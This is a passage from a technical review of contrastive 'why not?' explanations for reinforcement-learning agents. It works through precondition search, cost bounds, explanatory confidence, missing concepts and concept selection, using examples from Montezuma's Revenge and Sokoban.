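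The harder problem is that too many of these candidates remain. If "no skull on the left" is true in every state where the action works, then so is "no skull on the left, or holding the key", and so is any other condition that joins "no skull on the left" to more concepts with "or". With ten concepts there are 512 such conditions, so the program needs a rule for choosing among them, such as preferring the shortest.

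The longest candidate joins all ten concepts, each in the version that is false in the failing state. It means "something on this list must be different". The program can rule it out only by finding a state where the action works even though every concept has the same value as in the failing state. Such a pair of states would violate the equation for transitions, so no symbolic model over these concepts could explain the failure. Without such a pair, the search will always return a condition, but it may have too many parts to be useful to the user.

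### Bounding the cost of a foil

A foil that reaches the goal at too high a cost needs a different kind of explanation. The game may calculate costs in a complicated way, but the user only needs enough information to see that the foil costs more than the plan. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore define an abstract cost function, which gives the lowest cost of an action over all symbolic states in which certain concepts are true:

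C_abs({c₁, …, c_k}, a) = min { C*(s, a) : {c₁, …, c_k} ⊆ s }

If the value is 10, the action costs at least 10 whenever those concepts hold. Adding a concept cannot lower the bound, because it leaves fewer states to take the minimum over.

For a foil with actions a₁ to a_m, the program looks for a set of true concepts at each step so that the bounds add up to more than the cost of the plan. It also tries to use few concepts. The search works like this:

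1. Allow one concept per step.
2. Go through the foil. At each step, look at the concepts that are true before the action and choose the set, within the allowed size, that gives the highest bound for that action.
3. Add up the bounds. If the total is higher than the plan's cost, return the chosen concepts and bounds.
4. Otherwise, allow one more concept per step and repeat.
5. If the total is still too low when every concept is allowed, report that the vocabulary is incomplete.

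The pseudocode in the paper's main text looks up the concepts after each action, but the revised version in the appendix correctly looks them up before. Pushing the box also moves the player, so after a push from a pink cell, the player may no longer be on a pink cell.

In one version of Sokoban, a push costs 10 while the switch is off, and every other action costs 1. The agent's plan turns the switch on first, so its ten moves and two pushes cost 12. The user's foil, the alternative they propose, goes straight to the box. It takes four moves and two pushes, half as many actions, but costs 4 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 24 because the switch is still off.

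Without any concepts, the program can only establish that each action costs at least 1. These bounds add up to 6, which doesn't show that the foil is worse than the plan. With one concept per step, the program can use "the switch is off" for both pushes. The bounds then add up to 24, which exceeds the plan's cost of 12, so the search stops. If pushing had a high cost only when the switch was off and the player was also on a pink cell, neither concept alone would raise the bound above 1, and the program would have to allow two concepts per step.

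Even this short explanation is longer than necessary. Explaining one of the two pushes is enough, because 10 + 5 × 1 = 15 is already more than 12. The search raises the limit for all steps together, so it doesn't look for the single step that is easiest to explain. It may also attach an irrelevant concept to an ordinary move, such as "moving up costs at least 1 when there is a wall on the left", which is true even without the wall. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't optimal, but found it effective enough for their tests.

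A more serious problem is that the program can't check every state, so it uses the lowest cost among its samples. This can't be lower than the true minimum, but it can easily be higher. Suppose the program samples five states in which the box is next to a wall, and the switch happens to be off in all of them. Every push costs 10, so the program sets 10 as the minimum cost of pushing when the box is next to a wall. This is wrong, because the same push costs 1 when the switch is on.

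If the switch were on in a fifth of all such states, five independent samples would all miss those states 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and 20 samples would miss them about 1% of the time. The search picks the concepts with the highest apparent bound, which makes these errors more likely to reach the user. A rare concept with only a few high-cost samples can have an apparent bound that equals or exceeds that of the real reason. The foil does cost more, since the program has already run it and added up its actual cost, but the stated reason is wrong and the user has no easy way to notice.

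Both Sokoban searches for costs found the expected explanation with a budget of 750 samples. The paper gives the worst-case running time as O(|ℂ| × |π_f| × ℓ), the number of concepts times the length of the foil times the sampling budget. With Sokoban-cell's 64 concepts and a six-action foil, that would be 64 × 6 × 750 = 288,000 operations.

This formula leaves out the number of concept sets that the program may have to compare at each step. Half of the 64 concepts are negations of the other half, so exactly 32 are true in any state:

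| Concepts per set | Sets to compare at each step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 496 |
| 3 | 4,960 |
| 4 | 35,960 |

The concepts can be combined into about 4.3 billion sets. The researchers saved time by calculating the lowest cost for all sets of a given size once per action and then looking up the results, but the table still grows quickly with the size of the sets. In both Sokoban games, a single concept was enough to account for the high-cost pushes, so the experiments don't show how well the search would work when a cost depends on four or five concepts together.

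All of this assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state. For games with an element of chance, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest running the foil several times and explaining its worst, best or most likely outcome. Almost any foil looks bad if the program compares its worst outcome with a typical run of the plan, so a fair comparison has to treat both the same way.

### Other ways to answer "why not?"

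Missing preconditions and cost bounds are only one kind of contrastive explanation for learned agents. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and has a separate category for methods that turn the agent's task into a readable model. Other methods compare what the agent expects to gain from two actions, or what would happen after each of them. If the user asks why Joe doesn't walk left through the skull, the answers might look like this:

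| Method | What it needs | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | a model to sample and concept classifiers | Moving left requires that there is no skull on the left. |
| Reward decomposition | an agent trained on separate types of reward | Walking left saves 2 points of time but loses 100 points for dying. |
| Expected consequences | a model to simulate and classifiers for states and outcomes | Jumping leads to the key. Walking left leads to the skull and death. |
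| Embedded self-prediction | an agent that chooses actions using named predictions | The predicted chance of dying accounts for most of the difference. |

Only the missing precondition gives the user a rule about the game. The other answers contain information that a precondition leaves out, such as how much worse the foil is or which prediction made the agent reject it.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from the fact that many games add up several kinds of reward. A lunar lander, for example, may lose points for fuel and gain them for landing safely. Their agent learns a separate value Q_c(s, a) for each type of reward c, and chooses the action with the highest total. To explain why it prefers action a to action b, the program subtracts one set of values from the other:

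Δ_c = Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, b)

Suppose firing the main engine is better than doing nothing by 6 points for avoiding a crash and 5 for getting closer to the landing pad, but worse by 5 points for fuel and 3 for tilt. To keep the explanation short, the program looks for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages add up to 8, so the 6 points for avoiding a crash are not enough, and the explanation must also include the 5 points for getting closer to the landing pad, for a total of 11.

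The values must describe what the agent will actually do next. An earlier method, HRA, calculates the value for each type of reward as if the agent would go on to maximise that reward alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid world, where the agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. According to HRA's values, the agent would collect some gold later and still get the treasure, but its policy did neither. Their own method calculates every value as if the agent would go on to choose the actions with the highest total value. They proved that this converges to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table.

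van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, are closer to Sreedharan and colleagues, because they also simulate the foil and translate the results with classifiers. Their user doesn't have to spell out a complete sequence of actions. A foil can be a general instruction, such as "go right until you reach a wall, then go up". The program adds a bonus to the agent's values for the actions that the user suggested:

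Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t contains the agent's learned values, Q_I the bonus, and Q_f the values that define the foil. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy. The program then simulates both policies and reports the consequences that occur under only one of them. In the example, these could include reaching the goal, falling into a trap or ending up next to a monster.

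This approach handles vague questions better than a search that needs an exact foil. But the program may simulate something slightly different from what the user had in mind, because the agent can depart from the suggestion when another action promises more reward. The developer also has to label outcomes as good or bad, and Sreedharan and colleagues doubt that individual actions can always be labeled this way. For example, attacking the skull gets Joe to the key and is bad only because of its cost.

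Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, object that explanations from simulated consequences have no connection to the calculation that produced the agent's preference. The same objection applies to preconditions found by sampling. To solve this, they build the agent so that it has to use readable predictions. One network predicts quantities that people have named, such as future fuel use or whether the lander will land safely. A second network uses only these predictions to compute a value for each action.

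If the second network multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight, the explanation is easy to calculate. Suppose one action raises the predicted chance of a safe landing by 0.3, with a weight of 50, and uses 2 more units of fuel, with a weight of −3. The landing contributes 15 points and the fuel −6, which add up to the agent's full preference of 9 points. For more complicated networks, Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method that averages the network's sensitivity to each prediction along a straight line between the two sets of predictions. The contributions still add up to the exact difference. If a network squares its one input, for example, changing the input from 1 to 3 raises the output by 8. The average slope between those inputs is 4 and the input changes by 2, so the calculated contribution is also 8.

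Forcing the agent to work this way did not hurt its performance. In Lunar Lander and CartPole, it performed statistically indistinguishably from standard agents over ten training runs. In a strategy game built on StarCraft II, a version with 17 named features won nearly all its games against the opponent it trained with. But the method can't explain an agent already trained in the usual way, and people have to choose the features before training starts.

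Users may not be better off with a contrastive explanation. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports a user study in which complete explanations of a policy generally worked better than contrastive ones when they were the same length or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. The study contrasted whole policies, so the result may not apply to a question about one foil.

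The difference between explaining a task and explaining an agent is clearest when the agent makes a mistake. In one of Lin and colleagues' CartPole examples, the agent preferred to push left even though the cart was already moving left near the left end of the track. The explanation showed that the agent was putting too much weight on the angle of the pole and too little on the edge of the track. In the mirror-image situation at the right end, it correctly pushed the cart back towards the middle. Lin and colleagues concluded that the agent needed more training on the left side. A search for preconditions could have found that pushing left is dangerous there, but it could not have shown why the agent preferred it.

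## How confident the system can be in an explanation

Every candidate explanation comes from the user's own list of concepts. If a player wrongly suspects that Joe can't walk without the key, "holding the key" is on the list, and a search that stops too early may return it. The player would then think the suspicion was confirmed. Sreedharan and colleagues give this risk of confirmation bias as one reason to attach a probability to each explanation. They call it explanatory confidence and define it as the probability, given the sampled states, that the stated precondition or cost bound belongs to the exact symbolic model of the region around the plan and the foil.

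### Why one mistake can remove the right answer

The strict search eliminates a concept as soon as the action works in one state where the classifier outputs "no". Suppose "no skull on the left" is a precondition of moving left, and its classifier misses it in 1% of the states where it holds. The concept holds in every state where moving left works, so it survives the search only if the classifier is right every time. Over 500 such states, the chance of that is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the search eliminates the correct concept 99.3% of the time. With an error rate of 0.28%, the average for the Montezuma classifiers, it would still do so about 75% of the time, and more often with more samples.

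When no candidates remain, the program reports that the vocabulary is incomplete, even though the user has already named the right concept. Sreedharan and colleagues found that no candidates remained with some of the Montezuma classifiers.

A simple fix is to tolerate a few exceptions. The system in *From Pixels to Predicates* keeps a fact as a precondition if it holds in more than a set percentage of an action's transitions. With a 95% threshold, "no skull on the left" would be kept despite a 1% error rate, but so would any irrelevant fact that holds in 99.95% of states. To separate real preconditions from irrelevant facts, the program also has to account for how often each fact holds regardless of the action.

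### The update for a precondition

Let p be the base rate of a concept c, meaning the share of all sampled states in which it holds. The program draws a state where the action works and finds that c holds there. If c is a precondition, this had to happen, so its probability was 1. If c is not a precondition, Sreedharan and colleagues assume that c holds as often in states where the action works as it does elsewhere, so the probability was p. With a prior probability π that c is a precondition, Bayes' rule gives:

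P(c is a precondition | c holds) = π / (π + p(1 − π))

Each such state multiplies the odds that c is a precondition by 1/p. If the prior is one half, the odds start at 1 and reach (1/p)ⁿ after n states, which makes the confidence:

1 / (1 + pⁿ)

| Base rate p | States where the action works and c holds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.995 |
| 0.9995 | 500 | 0.56 |
| 0.9995 | 6,930 | 0.97 |

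Five states are enough to make a concept a convincing precondition if it holds half the time, but even 500 add very little evidence if it is nearly always true, because it would probably have been present in them anyway.

The formula also treats the states as independent draws, but states from a random walk are not independent. If a skull stays in the same place for 50 consecutive steps, the program counts 50 observations. For a concept with a base rate of 0.9, that would give a confidence of 0.995, although the 50 states provide little more evidence than a single observation, which would give 0.53.

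### Adding classifier errors

So far the classifier has been perfect, and one successful state without c still reduces the confidence to zero. The probabilistic search instead treats the classifier's output as noisy evidence. Let t be the probability that it outputs "yes" when the concept holds, and f the probability that it outputs "yes" when the concept doesn't hold. In a state where the action works, the two outputs then have these probabilities:

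| Output | If c is a precondition | If c is not a precondition |
|---|---|---|
| yes | t | tp + f(1 − p) |
| no | 1 − t | (1 − t)p + (1 − f)(1 − p) |

The program divides the middle column by the right-hand one and multiplies the odds by the result. With t = 0.99, f = 0.01 and p = 0.5, a "yes" multiplies the odds by 1.98 and a "no" by 0.02, so one "no" cancels about six "yes" outputs. After ten "yes" outputs and one "no", the confidence is 0.95, so confidence in a true precondition can recover from an occasional wrong output.

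The search removes a candidate only when its probability falls below a cutoff, which was 0.01 in the experiments. In this example, a single "no" lowers the probability from 0.5 to about 0.02, so the candidate survives. A second "no" in a row would remove it permanently.

Classifier errors matter most for concepts that are nearly always true. With the same error rates and p = 0.9995, a "yes" multiplies the odds by only 1.0005, and a "no" by 0.953. A true precondition would typically produce 495 "yes" outputs and five "no" outputs in 500 states. These almost cancel out, so the confidence is 0.50 instead of the 0.56 that a perfect classifier would give.

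Sreedharan and colleagues estimated the error rates from their test sets, some of which were small. For Sokoban-cell, the test set had about 53 positive examples, 30% of an average of 178. A classifier that misses 2% of positive cases has roughly a one-in-three chance of getting all 53 right. If the program then uses a miss rate of zero, the first miss during the search eliminates the concept, as in the strict version.

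### The same calculation for costs

For a cost bound, the hypothesis is that an action costs at least k whenever concept c holds. If the hypothesis is true, every use of the action with c present costs at least k. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that if c does not affect the cost, a use with c present costs at least k with probability q, the share of all sampled uses of the action that cost at least k. With a perfect classifier and a prior of one half, the confidence after n samples with c present, all costing at least k, is 1 / (1 + qⁿ).

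This helps with the false bound in the earlier Sokoban example, which came from five pushes next to a wall while the switch happened to be off. If 80% of all pushes cost 10, five samples give a confidence of only 0.75, which suggests the program should keep sampling.

The search still puts the highest bound first and uses this number only to break ties. In a game with more varied costs, a bound of 12 based on two samples would rank above a bound of 10 based on 200.

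The confidence can also be low for a bound that is certainly true. Every action in Sokoban costs at least 1, so q = 1 for a bound of 1, and the confidence stays at one half however many samples the system takes. In effect, the calculation measures how strongly the samples link a concept to a high cost.

With a noisy classifier, some of the states with a "yes" output don't contain the concept. Each expensive sample with a "yes" output then multiplies the odds by:

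[tp + qf(1 − p)] / [q(tp + f(1 − p))]

If q = 0.3, a perfect classifier would multiply the odds by 3.3 with each sample. A classifier with t = 0.99 and f = 0.01 multiplies them by 3.1 for a concept that holds in 10% of states, but by only 1.2 for one that holds in 0.1% of states, because most of the classifier's "yes" outputs for the rarer concept are false alarms. Five samples give a confidence of 0.997 for the more common concept and 0.72 for the rarer one.

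### Right answers with low confidence

The probabilistic search found the expected answer in all seven tests. One of them was the precondition of pushing in Sokoban-switch, for which Sreedharan and colleagues plot the confidence on a graph. They report figures for the other six:

| Test | Expected answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma, first screen, three foils | not on the rope, not on the left ledge, no skull on the left | 0.5044 on average |
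| Montezuma, fourth level, one foil | clear of the crab below | 0.8604 |
| Sokoban-switch, cost | switch off | 0.9996 |
| Sokoban-cell, cost | on a pink cell | 0.998 |

The paper's confidence figures for the first screen are inconsistent. The main text gives 0.511 ± 0.001 as the lowest confidence for any foil, but the appendix gives a mean of 0.5044 for the three foils on that screen. A mean can't be lower than the lowest value, so the two figures can't describe the same runs. Both are barely above one half, so if the prior was one half, sampling added almost no support.

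Sreedharan and colleagues explain that the concepts on the first screen were very common, so finding them in states where the action worked was weak evidence. Yet for the foil with a confidence of 0.511, the search had eliminated every other candidate after about 100 samples. Most of the eliminated candidates were probably concepts such as "on a ladder", which are absent from most states, so the search soon found the action working without them.

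The calculation also leaves out some evidence. It updates each candidate separately, using only states where the action worked. The failing state determines which concepts are candidates but doesn't affect their probabilities. If the vocabulary is complete, at least one of the ten candidates must be a precondition, because otherwise the action would have worked. Suppose the nine rivals each have a probability of 0.01, the most they could have after elimination, and treat the candidates as independent. The probability of the remaining one then rises from 0.511 to:

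0.511 / (1 − 0.489 × 0.99⁹) ≈ 0.92

This figure depends on the user having named the real reason, which the method is supposed to test. If the user's list may have gaps, the lower number is safer to report.

Seven tests are too few to show whether the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that answers with a confidence of 0.51 are right about 51% of the time. Even with perfect calibration, three such answers would all be right 13% of the time by chance. The researchers also made sure the Montezuma vocabulary contained the right answers, so these tests don't show how confident the program would be in the best wrong answer if the right one were missing.

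### How well the assumptions hold

Sreedharan and colleagues used 10,000 episodes of random walks in Sokoban, starting from states along the plan, to check both of their assumptions about frequencies. For preconditions, they compared how often each irrelevant concept held in states where an action worked with how often it held overall. The largest difference was 0.018, for "empty above" when the player pushes up, and the average for each action was below 0.005. For costs, they compared how often an action was expensive when an irrelevant concept was present with how often it was expensive overall. The differences were larger, up to about 0.11, with averages between 0.04 and 0.05.

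A difference of 0.018 is harmless for a concept that holds half the time, but not for one that is nearly always true. Suppose an irrelevant concept holds in 98% of all states but in 99.8% of the states where the action works. If it holds in all of 100 such working states, the formula gives a confidence of 0.88. The correct calculation, which uses 0.998 instead of 0.98, gives 0.55. The researchers didn't report a test in Montezuma, where the important concepts were nearly always true.

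The experiments also assumed that the concepts were independent of each other. Sreedharan and colleagues didn't test this assumption, because they could see that many of the concepts from the Sokoban survey were correlated and some described the same thing. The general form of their formula allows for correlations by replacing p with the probability of the concept given all the others in the state.

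Suppose the user has named both "no skull on the left" and "nothing dangerous on the left", and the two always agree. Each concept predicts the other perfectly, so p = 1 and the confidence in each stays at 0.5, as it should, because the samples can't separate them. If the program assumes independence and each concept has a base rate of 0.5, the confidence in both reaches 0.97 after five states. Either would be a fine explanation if they meant the same thing. But if they agree only because the samples come from a small area, as with the skull and the rope earlier, the program may assign very high confidence to a concept that fits the samples only by coincidence.

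### Deciding when to answer

The program needs a confidence threshold below which it won't give an explanation, but no threshold can accept a true precondition at 0.51 and reject a false one at 0.56. A threshold of 0.6 would withhold the correct answer for at least one of the first-screen foils and, judging by their mean, probably for all three. Lowering it to 0.5 would let those answers through, along with irrelevant concepts like the one that reached 0.56 in the first table.

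Sreedharan and colleagues leave the threshold to whoever is responsible for the system, but also suggest deriving it from the penalty for a wrong explanation, which could include the user's resulting mistakes and loss of trust. If a correct explanation has benefit G and a wrong one does harm L, the program should answer when its confidence exceeds L / (L + G). If L is three times G, the threshold is 0.75. Sreedharan and Kambhampati mention another option, which is to show the uncertainty to the user. For example, the program could add that it found no exception in 500 states, but that the concept is nearly always true anyway.

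Better sampling would often help more than a better threshold. To test a precondition that holds in 99.95% of states, the program can look for the rare states without it and try the action there. If the action succeeds, the concept isn't a precondition. If the action fails, confidence that the concept is a precondition rises, but by less when the action often fails for other reasons. If it fails for other reasons half the time, five failures in five independent tries would give a confidence of 0.97. Random sampling would need almost 7,000 states to reach the same confidence. Testing the rare states is practical in Atari because the program can start from saved states in which a skull is next to Joe.

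Some recent systems for learning action models already choose their experiments in a related way. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) presents OHCAM, which uses its current beliefs to guide exploration and adds hypotheses as it learns. The paper reports that OHCAM needs few interactions and copes with noisy observations.

### What learning theory can guarantee

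Research on action-model learning offers guarantees of a different kind. Stern and Juba start from two limits on what successful plans can reveal. A precondition must be among the facts that held every time the action ran, but perhaps none of those facts is a precondition:

∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ the facts common to all states in which a ran

To be safe, their planner treats every fact in the upper limit as a precondition. Their main theorem gives the number of example plans that is enough to make it rare for this caution to hide a solution:

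m ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of variables that describe a state, and d the largest number of values a variable can take. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner will then solve all but a fraction ε of new solvable problems from the same source. For Sokoban-switch, with eight actions, 18 yes-or-no concepts and ε and δ both set to 0.05, this is about 5,800 successful plans.

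Those plans would not guarantee a correct explanation. Stern and Juba point out that no finite number of plans is sure to reveal the exact action model, because an agent may use an action only in a narrow range of situations. Leaving out preconditions is no safer. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) gives the extreme example of a model with the right effects and no preconditions, which is consistent with every successful run but may lead a planner to produce plans that fail.

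In *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms*, Stern, Lamanna and colleagues prefer to judge a learned model by its predictions and the problems it solves rather than by how closely its text matches a reference model. This is partly because a learned model may include facts that hold in every reachable state, which are harmless because they never block an action. Such facts can't produce a false explanation either, because a fact is a candidate explanation only if it is absent from the failing state. The risk comes from facts that are almost always true but happen to be false when the foil fails.

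Stern and Juba also assume that the learner observes every state correctly. If a classifier misses a real precondition even once, the learner drops that concept from the upper limit and the plans are no longer safe.

Other researchers have worked on learning from noisy observations. Mourão, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2012), in *Learning STRIPS Operators from Noisy and Incomplete Observations*, trained classifiers to predict how actions change a state, then derived explicit rules from the classifiers' parameters. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes a way to learn reward machines, which are small state machines that track an agent's progress through a task. The learner draws several plausible clean versions of each noisy record and learns from all of them.

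*Action Model Learning from Noisy Traces* (Lamanna and Serafini, 2024) describes the method most similar to explanatory confidence. The method represents all the preconditions, effects and noisy observations as variables in one probabilistic model, and calculates the probability that each fact is a precondition or an effect of an action. Explanatory confidence, by contrast, covers one component at a time and ignores the action's effects. In the paper's experiments, the learned models were more accurate than those of competing methods and much better at solving new problems. But neither measure shows whether facts with a probability of 0.9 are real preconditions nine times out of ten, which anyone setting a threshold would need to know.

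## When the user's concepts cannot express the reason

A confidence figure cannot make up for a concept that the user never named. An empty list of candidates is meant to reveal that a concept is missing, but the list can also be empty for other reasons. When the real precondition is missing, a wrong candidate may also remain in its place.

### What an empty list proves

Suppose a player lists "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "on the lowest level", but never mentions skulls. Joe, without the key, walks left into the skull on the lowest level and dies. The candidates are "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "not on the lowest level". A single sample can eliminate all three. In it, Joe walks left along the lowest level, still without the key, but the skull is far away and the move works. The player's concepts have the same values in both states, so no rule over them, however complicated,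 can tell the states apart. Unless a classifier has made a mistake, the player has to supply a new concept.

An empty list is weaker evidence of a missing concept if several states were needed to empty it. In the earlier sword example, one state can eliminate "no skull next to Joe" and another can eliminate "has a sword". The program then reports a gap, although the player has already named every concept needed and the program only has to join the two with "or".

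Sreedharan and colleagues report empty lists only in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and those were false alarms caused by classifier errors. The paper doesn't describe a test in which the researchers removed the right concept to see whether the program would detect that it was missing. The Sokoban vocabularies don't provide such a test either, because they combined the suggestions of six or seven students. A single student's list might well have lacked the switch or the pink cells.

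For costs, the program may have to search all 4.3 billion sets of concepts in Sokoban-cell before it reports a gap. It would be much quicker to first look up the bound for the full list of true concepts at each step. That bound is always the highest, so if the total is still too low, the program could skip the search.

### When the wrong concept survives

Suppose the player also lists "in the middle of the lowest floor", where the skull moves around. The samples come from short walks, and in these samples the skull happens to be on Joe's left whenever he is in the middle. "Not in the middle of the lowest floor" is then true in every sampled state where moving left works, so the program doesn't rule it out. The program's explanation is that Joe can't move left in the middle of the floor, and the player concludes that the floor is deadly.

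The confidence figure can be high despite the mistake. If Joe is outside the middle in 90% of all sampled states, 50 states where the move works give a confidence of 0.995. The formula treats any concept that isn't a precondition as unrelated to whether the move works, but being outside the middle correlates with the real precondition, which isn't on the list.

The match doesn't have to be perfect. If the concept is absent from one in 1,000 of the states where the move works, it has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of remaining a candidate after the strict search checks 500 of them. The probabilistic search tolerates more exceptions because it treats each one as a possible classifier error. This helps it keep a true precondition when the classifier is noisy, but it can also keep a false one that is nearly always present. With a classifier that is right 99% of the time and a concept that holds in 90%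 of states, one "no" cancels about 23 "yes" outputs, so confidence in the false reason tends to grow as long as fewer than about 4% of the outputs are "no".

Allowing "or" conditions makes a gap harder to detect. Only a working state with exactly the same concepts as the failing one can rule out the condition that joins every candidate with "or". In the first example, the walk along the empty floor provides such a state. But three concepts allow only eight different descriptions of a state, while ten allow 1,024. If the player adds seven concepts that describe Joe's position more precisely, the program may never sample a working state that matches the failing one. It will then return something like "Joe must be on a ladder, or hold the key, or be off the lowest level, or be closer to the rope", and the player won't learn that a concept is missing or that the skull matters.

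Deliberately testing rare states would also reduce this risk. The program could put Joe back in the middle of the floor when the skull is elsewhere and try the move again.

### Asking for the missing concept

When the user's concepts cannot express the reason, the system can ask the user for more. Sreedharan and Kambhampati warn that this could be very inefficient, since most of the new concepts may be irrelevant to the question. They would like the system to give the user a hint, but they regard this as an open problem.

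As a hint, the program could show the player two screens with the same concepts but different outcomes and ask what is different about the one where Joe dies. A person would probably notice the skull at once. This would work less well if the screens differed in many ways, so the program should choose the most similar pair it can find.

Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest highlighting parts of the image instead, as in an interface by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues (2018) that highlights regions according to their relevance to a network's decision and lets people name them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player might see a highlighted skull and type "skull". But the explanation may also depend on something that isn't there, such as a sword missing from Joe's inventory, and an empty slot is harder to name. Sreedharan and Kambhampati acknowledge that future interfaces should handle concepts that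 don't correspond to one part of the image.

With a shared database of concepts, the program may not need to ask. It can run every stored classifier on the states it has already sampled and look for a concept that fits. But the more concepts it tries, the more will fit by chance. Suppose a database has 1,000 irrelevant concepts, each of which holds in 1% of states, independently of the others. About ten of them will be true in the failing state, so their negations become candidate explanations. Each negation has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of holding in all of 100 states where the action works, so the player would be left with about four readable but false explanations. With 500 working states, the expected number falls to 0.07.

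### Learning a new concept from what it leads to

Once the user has named the missing concept, the program still needs a classifier for it. If the concept is rare, most randomly chosen screens won't contain it, and the user will spend a long time answering "no". *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) reduces this work by using what the user knows about cause and effect. Its system, PRESCA, lets people tell an agent which situations to avoid, but the same method could supply concepts for explanations.

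The test used a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent has to deliver a ladder, and can either make one from a plank or repair a broken one from a storage area. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the system has no concept for being there. It does have a concept for "has the broken ladder", and the user tells the system that the agent must be in the storage area to pick that ladder up.

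1. The agent acts at random until "has the broken ladder" changes from false to true. Just before that, it must have been in the storage area, so the program saves that state as a positive example.
2. The program takes short random walks from these examples and asks the user about the states it reaches. Many will also be in the storage area.
3. It collects negative examples by asking about random states, which are usually somewhere else.
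4. It trains a classifier on the answers and gives the agent a large penalty for entering any state where the classifier outputs "yes".

If the system has only a later concept, such as "has a ladder", it first has to learn the concepts in between. To ask fewer questions, it has the user draw boxes around the relevant part of a few images, then labels other images automatically by how closely they resemble the boxes. These labels are less reliable, so the system tracks how often they lead to real examples and goes back to asking questions if they rarely do.

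| Concept the system already knows | Links to "in the storage area" | Yes-or-no questions | Boxes | Questions if the user draws no boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has the broken ladder | 1 | 303 | 0 | – |
| has a ladder | 2 | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| ladder delivered | 3 | 382 | 30 | 689 |

In all three cases, the trained agent delivered the ladder and avoided the storage area on each of ten maps. An agent trained without the preference always went through it. The final classifier needed 100 positive and 200 negative examples, so 303 questions is close to the minimum. The main results don't include a comparison with random questions. If the storage area appeared in 5% of states, finding 100 positive examples at random would take about 2,000 questions.

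At five seconds each, 382 questions would take about half an hour, while labeling the 1,800 examples behind a typical Montezuma concept would take two and a half hours. But the "user" in these experiments was a program that always answered correctly. The method also relies on a concept staying true for several steps, because the agent usually has to do something specific to change it. This assumption suits concepts about a storage area better than concepts about a skull, which moves by itself.

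For explanations, the method could use the failed action in place of the broken ladder. The program already has states in which moving left failed, and many of them will have a skull on Joe's left. Others will have a wall or a ladder, so the user would still need to sort them. The method can't discover that skulls matter. Soni and colleagues assume that the user knows which concept is missing and what it leads to, but a player who asks why Joe can't walk left may know neither.

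### Choosing concepts by their effect on decisions

A large database creates the opposite problem, because somebody has to choose which of its concepts to use. Raman and colleagues propose an algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), that makes this choice automatically for agents that act on concepts. Under DRS, two states should share a description only if each action is worth about the same in both.

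Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Later rewards count for less, because each step multiplies them by a discount factor γ. The distance between two states is the largest difference for any action:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error ε is the largest distance between any two states with the same description. Suppose jumping is worth 8 points in two such states, but moving left is worth 7 in one and 0 in the other, where there is a skull. The distance between them is 7, so ε is at least 7 until the vocabulary includes a concept that distinguishes the two states.

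Raman and colleagues use an existing theorem to limit how much an agent can lose by seeing only the concepts:

loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.2 / 0.01 = 20. But if each reward is between 0 and 1, the agent can never earn more than 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, so the bound guarantees nothing. It is informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 here and 0.005 for γ = 0.99. Errors of up to 0.01 in the estimated Q-values can raise ε by 0.04, which adds 8 to the bound. Raman and colleagues note that the squared term is standard in this area and that a tighter bound would be difficult to obtain.

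DRS picks at most k concepts to minimise the sum of the distances between states that those concepts don't distinguish. The concepts must also separate a set share of the pairs that call for different actions. The paper proves that the algorithm finds the smallest possible ε, but only if that share is zero and the algorithm separates the most distant pairs first. The experiments used a share of 75% and dropped the ordering rule, which had lowered performance in one task, so the proof doesn't cover the version tested. This gap matters because minimising the sum doesn't always minimise ε, the largest of the distances. If one set of concepts leaves one pair unseparated at a distance of 5, and another leaves three pairs at a distance of 2 each, the first has the lower sum (5 against 6) but the higher ε (5 against 2).

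In practice, DRS often chose concepts well. Raman and colleagues used it to select a quarter of the concepts in each of five tasks and compared it with three simpler methods, one of which selected at random. With perfect concept labels, its agents outperformed those from the best alternative by 159% in CartPole, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in a grid world and 5% in Boxing. In Pong, DRS did poorly with perfect labels but was among the best methods with learned classifiers.

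A test on bird photographs is less convincing. Researchers usually use 112 hand-picked concepts out of 312, and DRS picked the same ones, but so did a method that simply chose the concepts that varied most.

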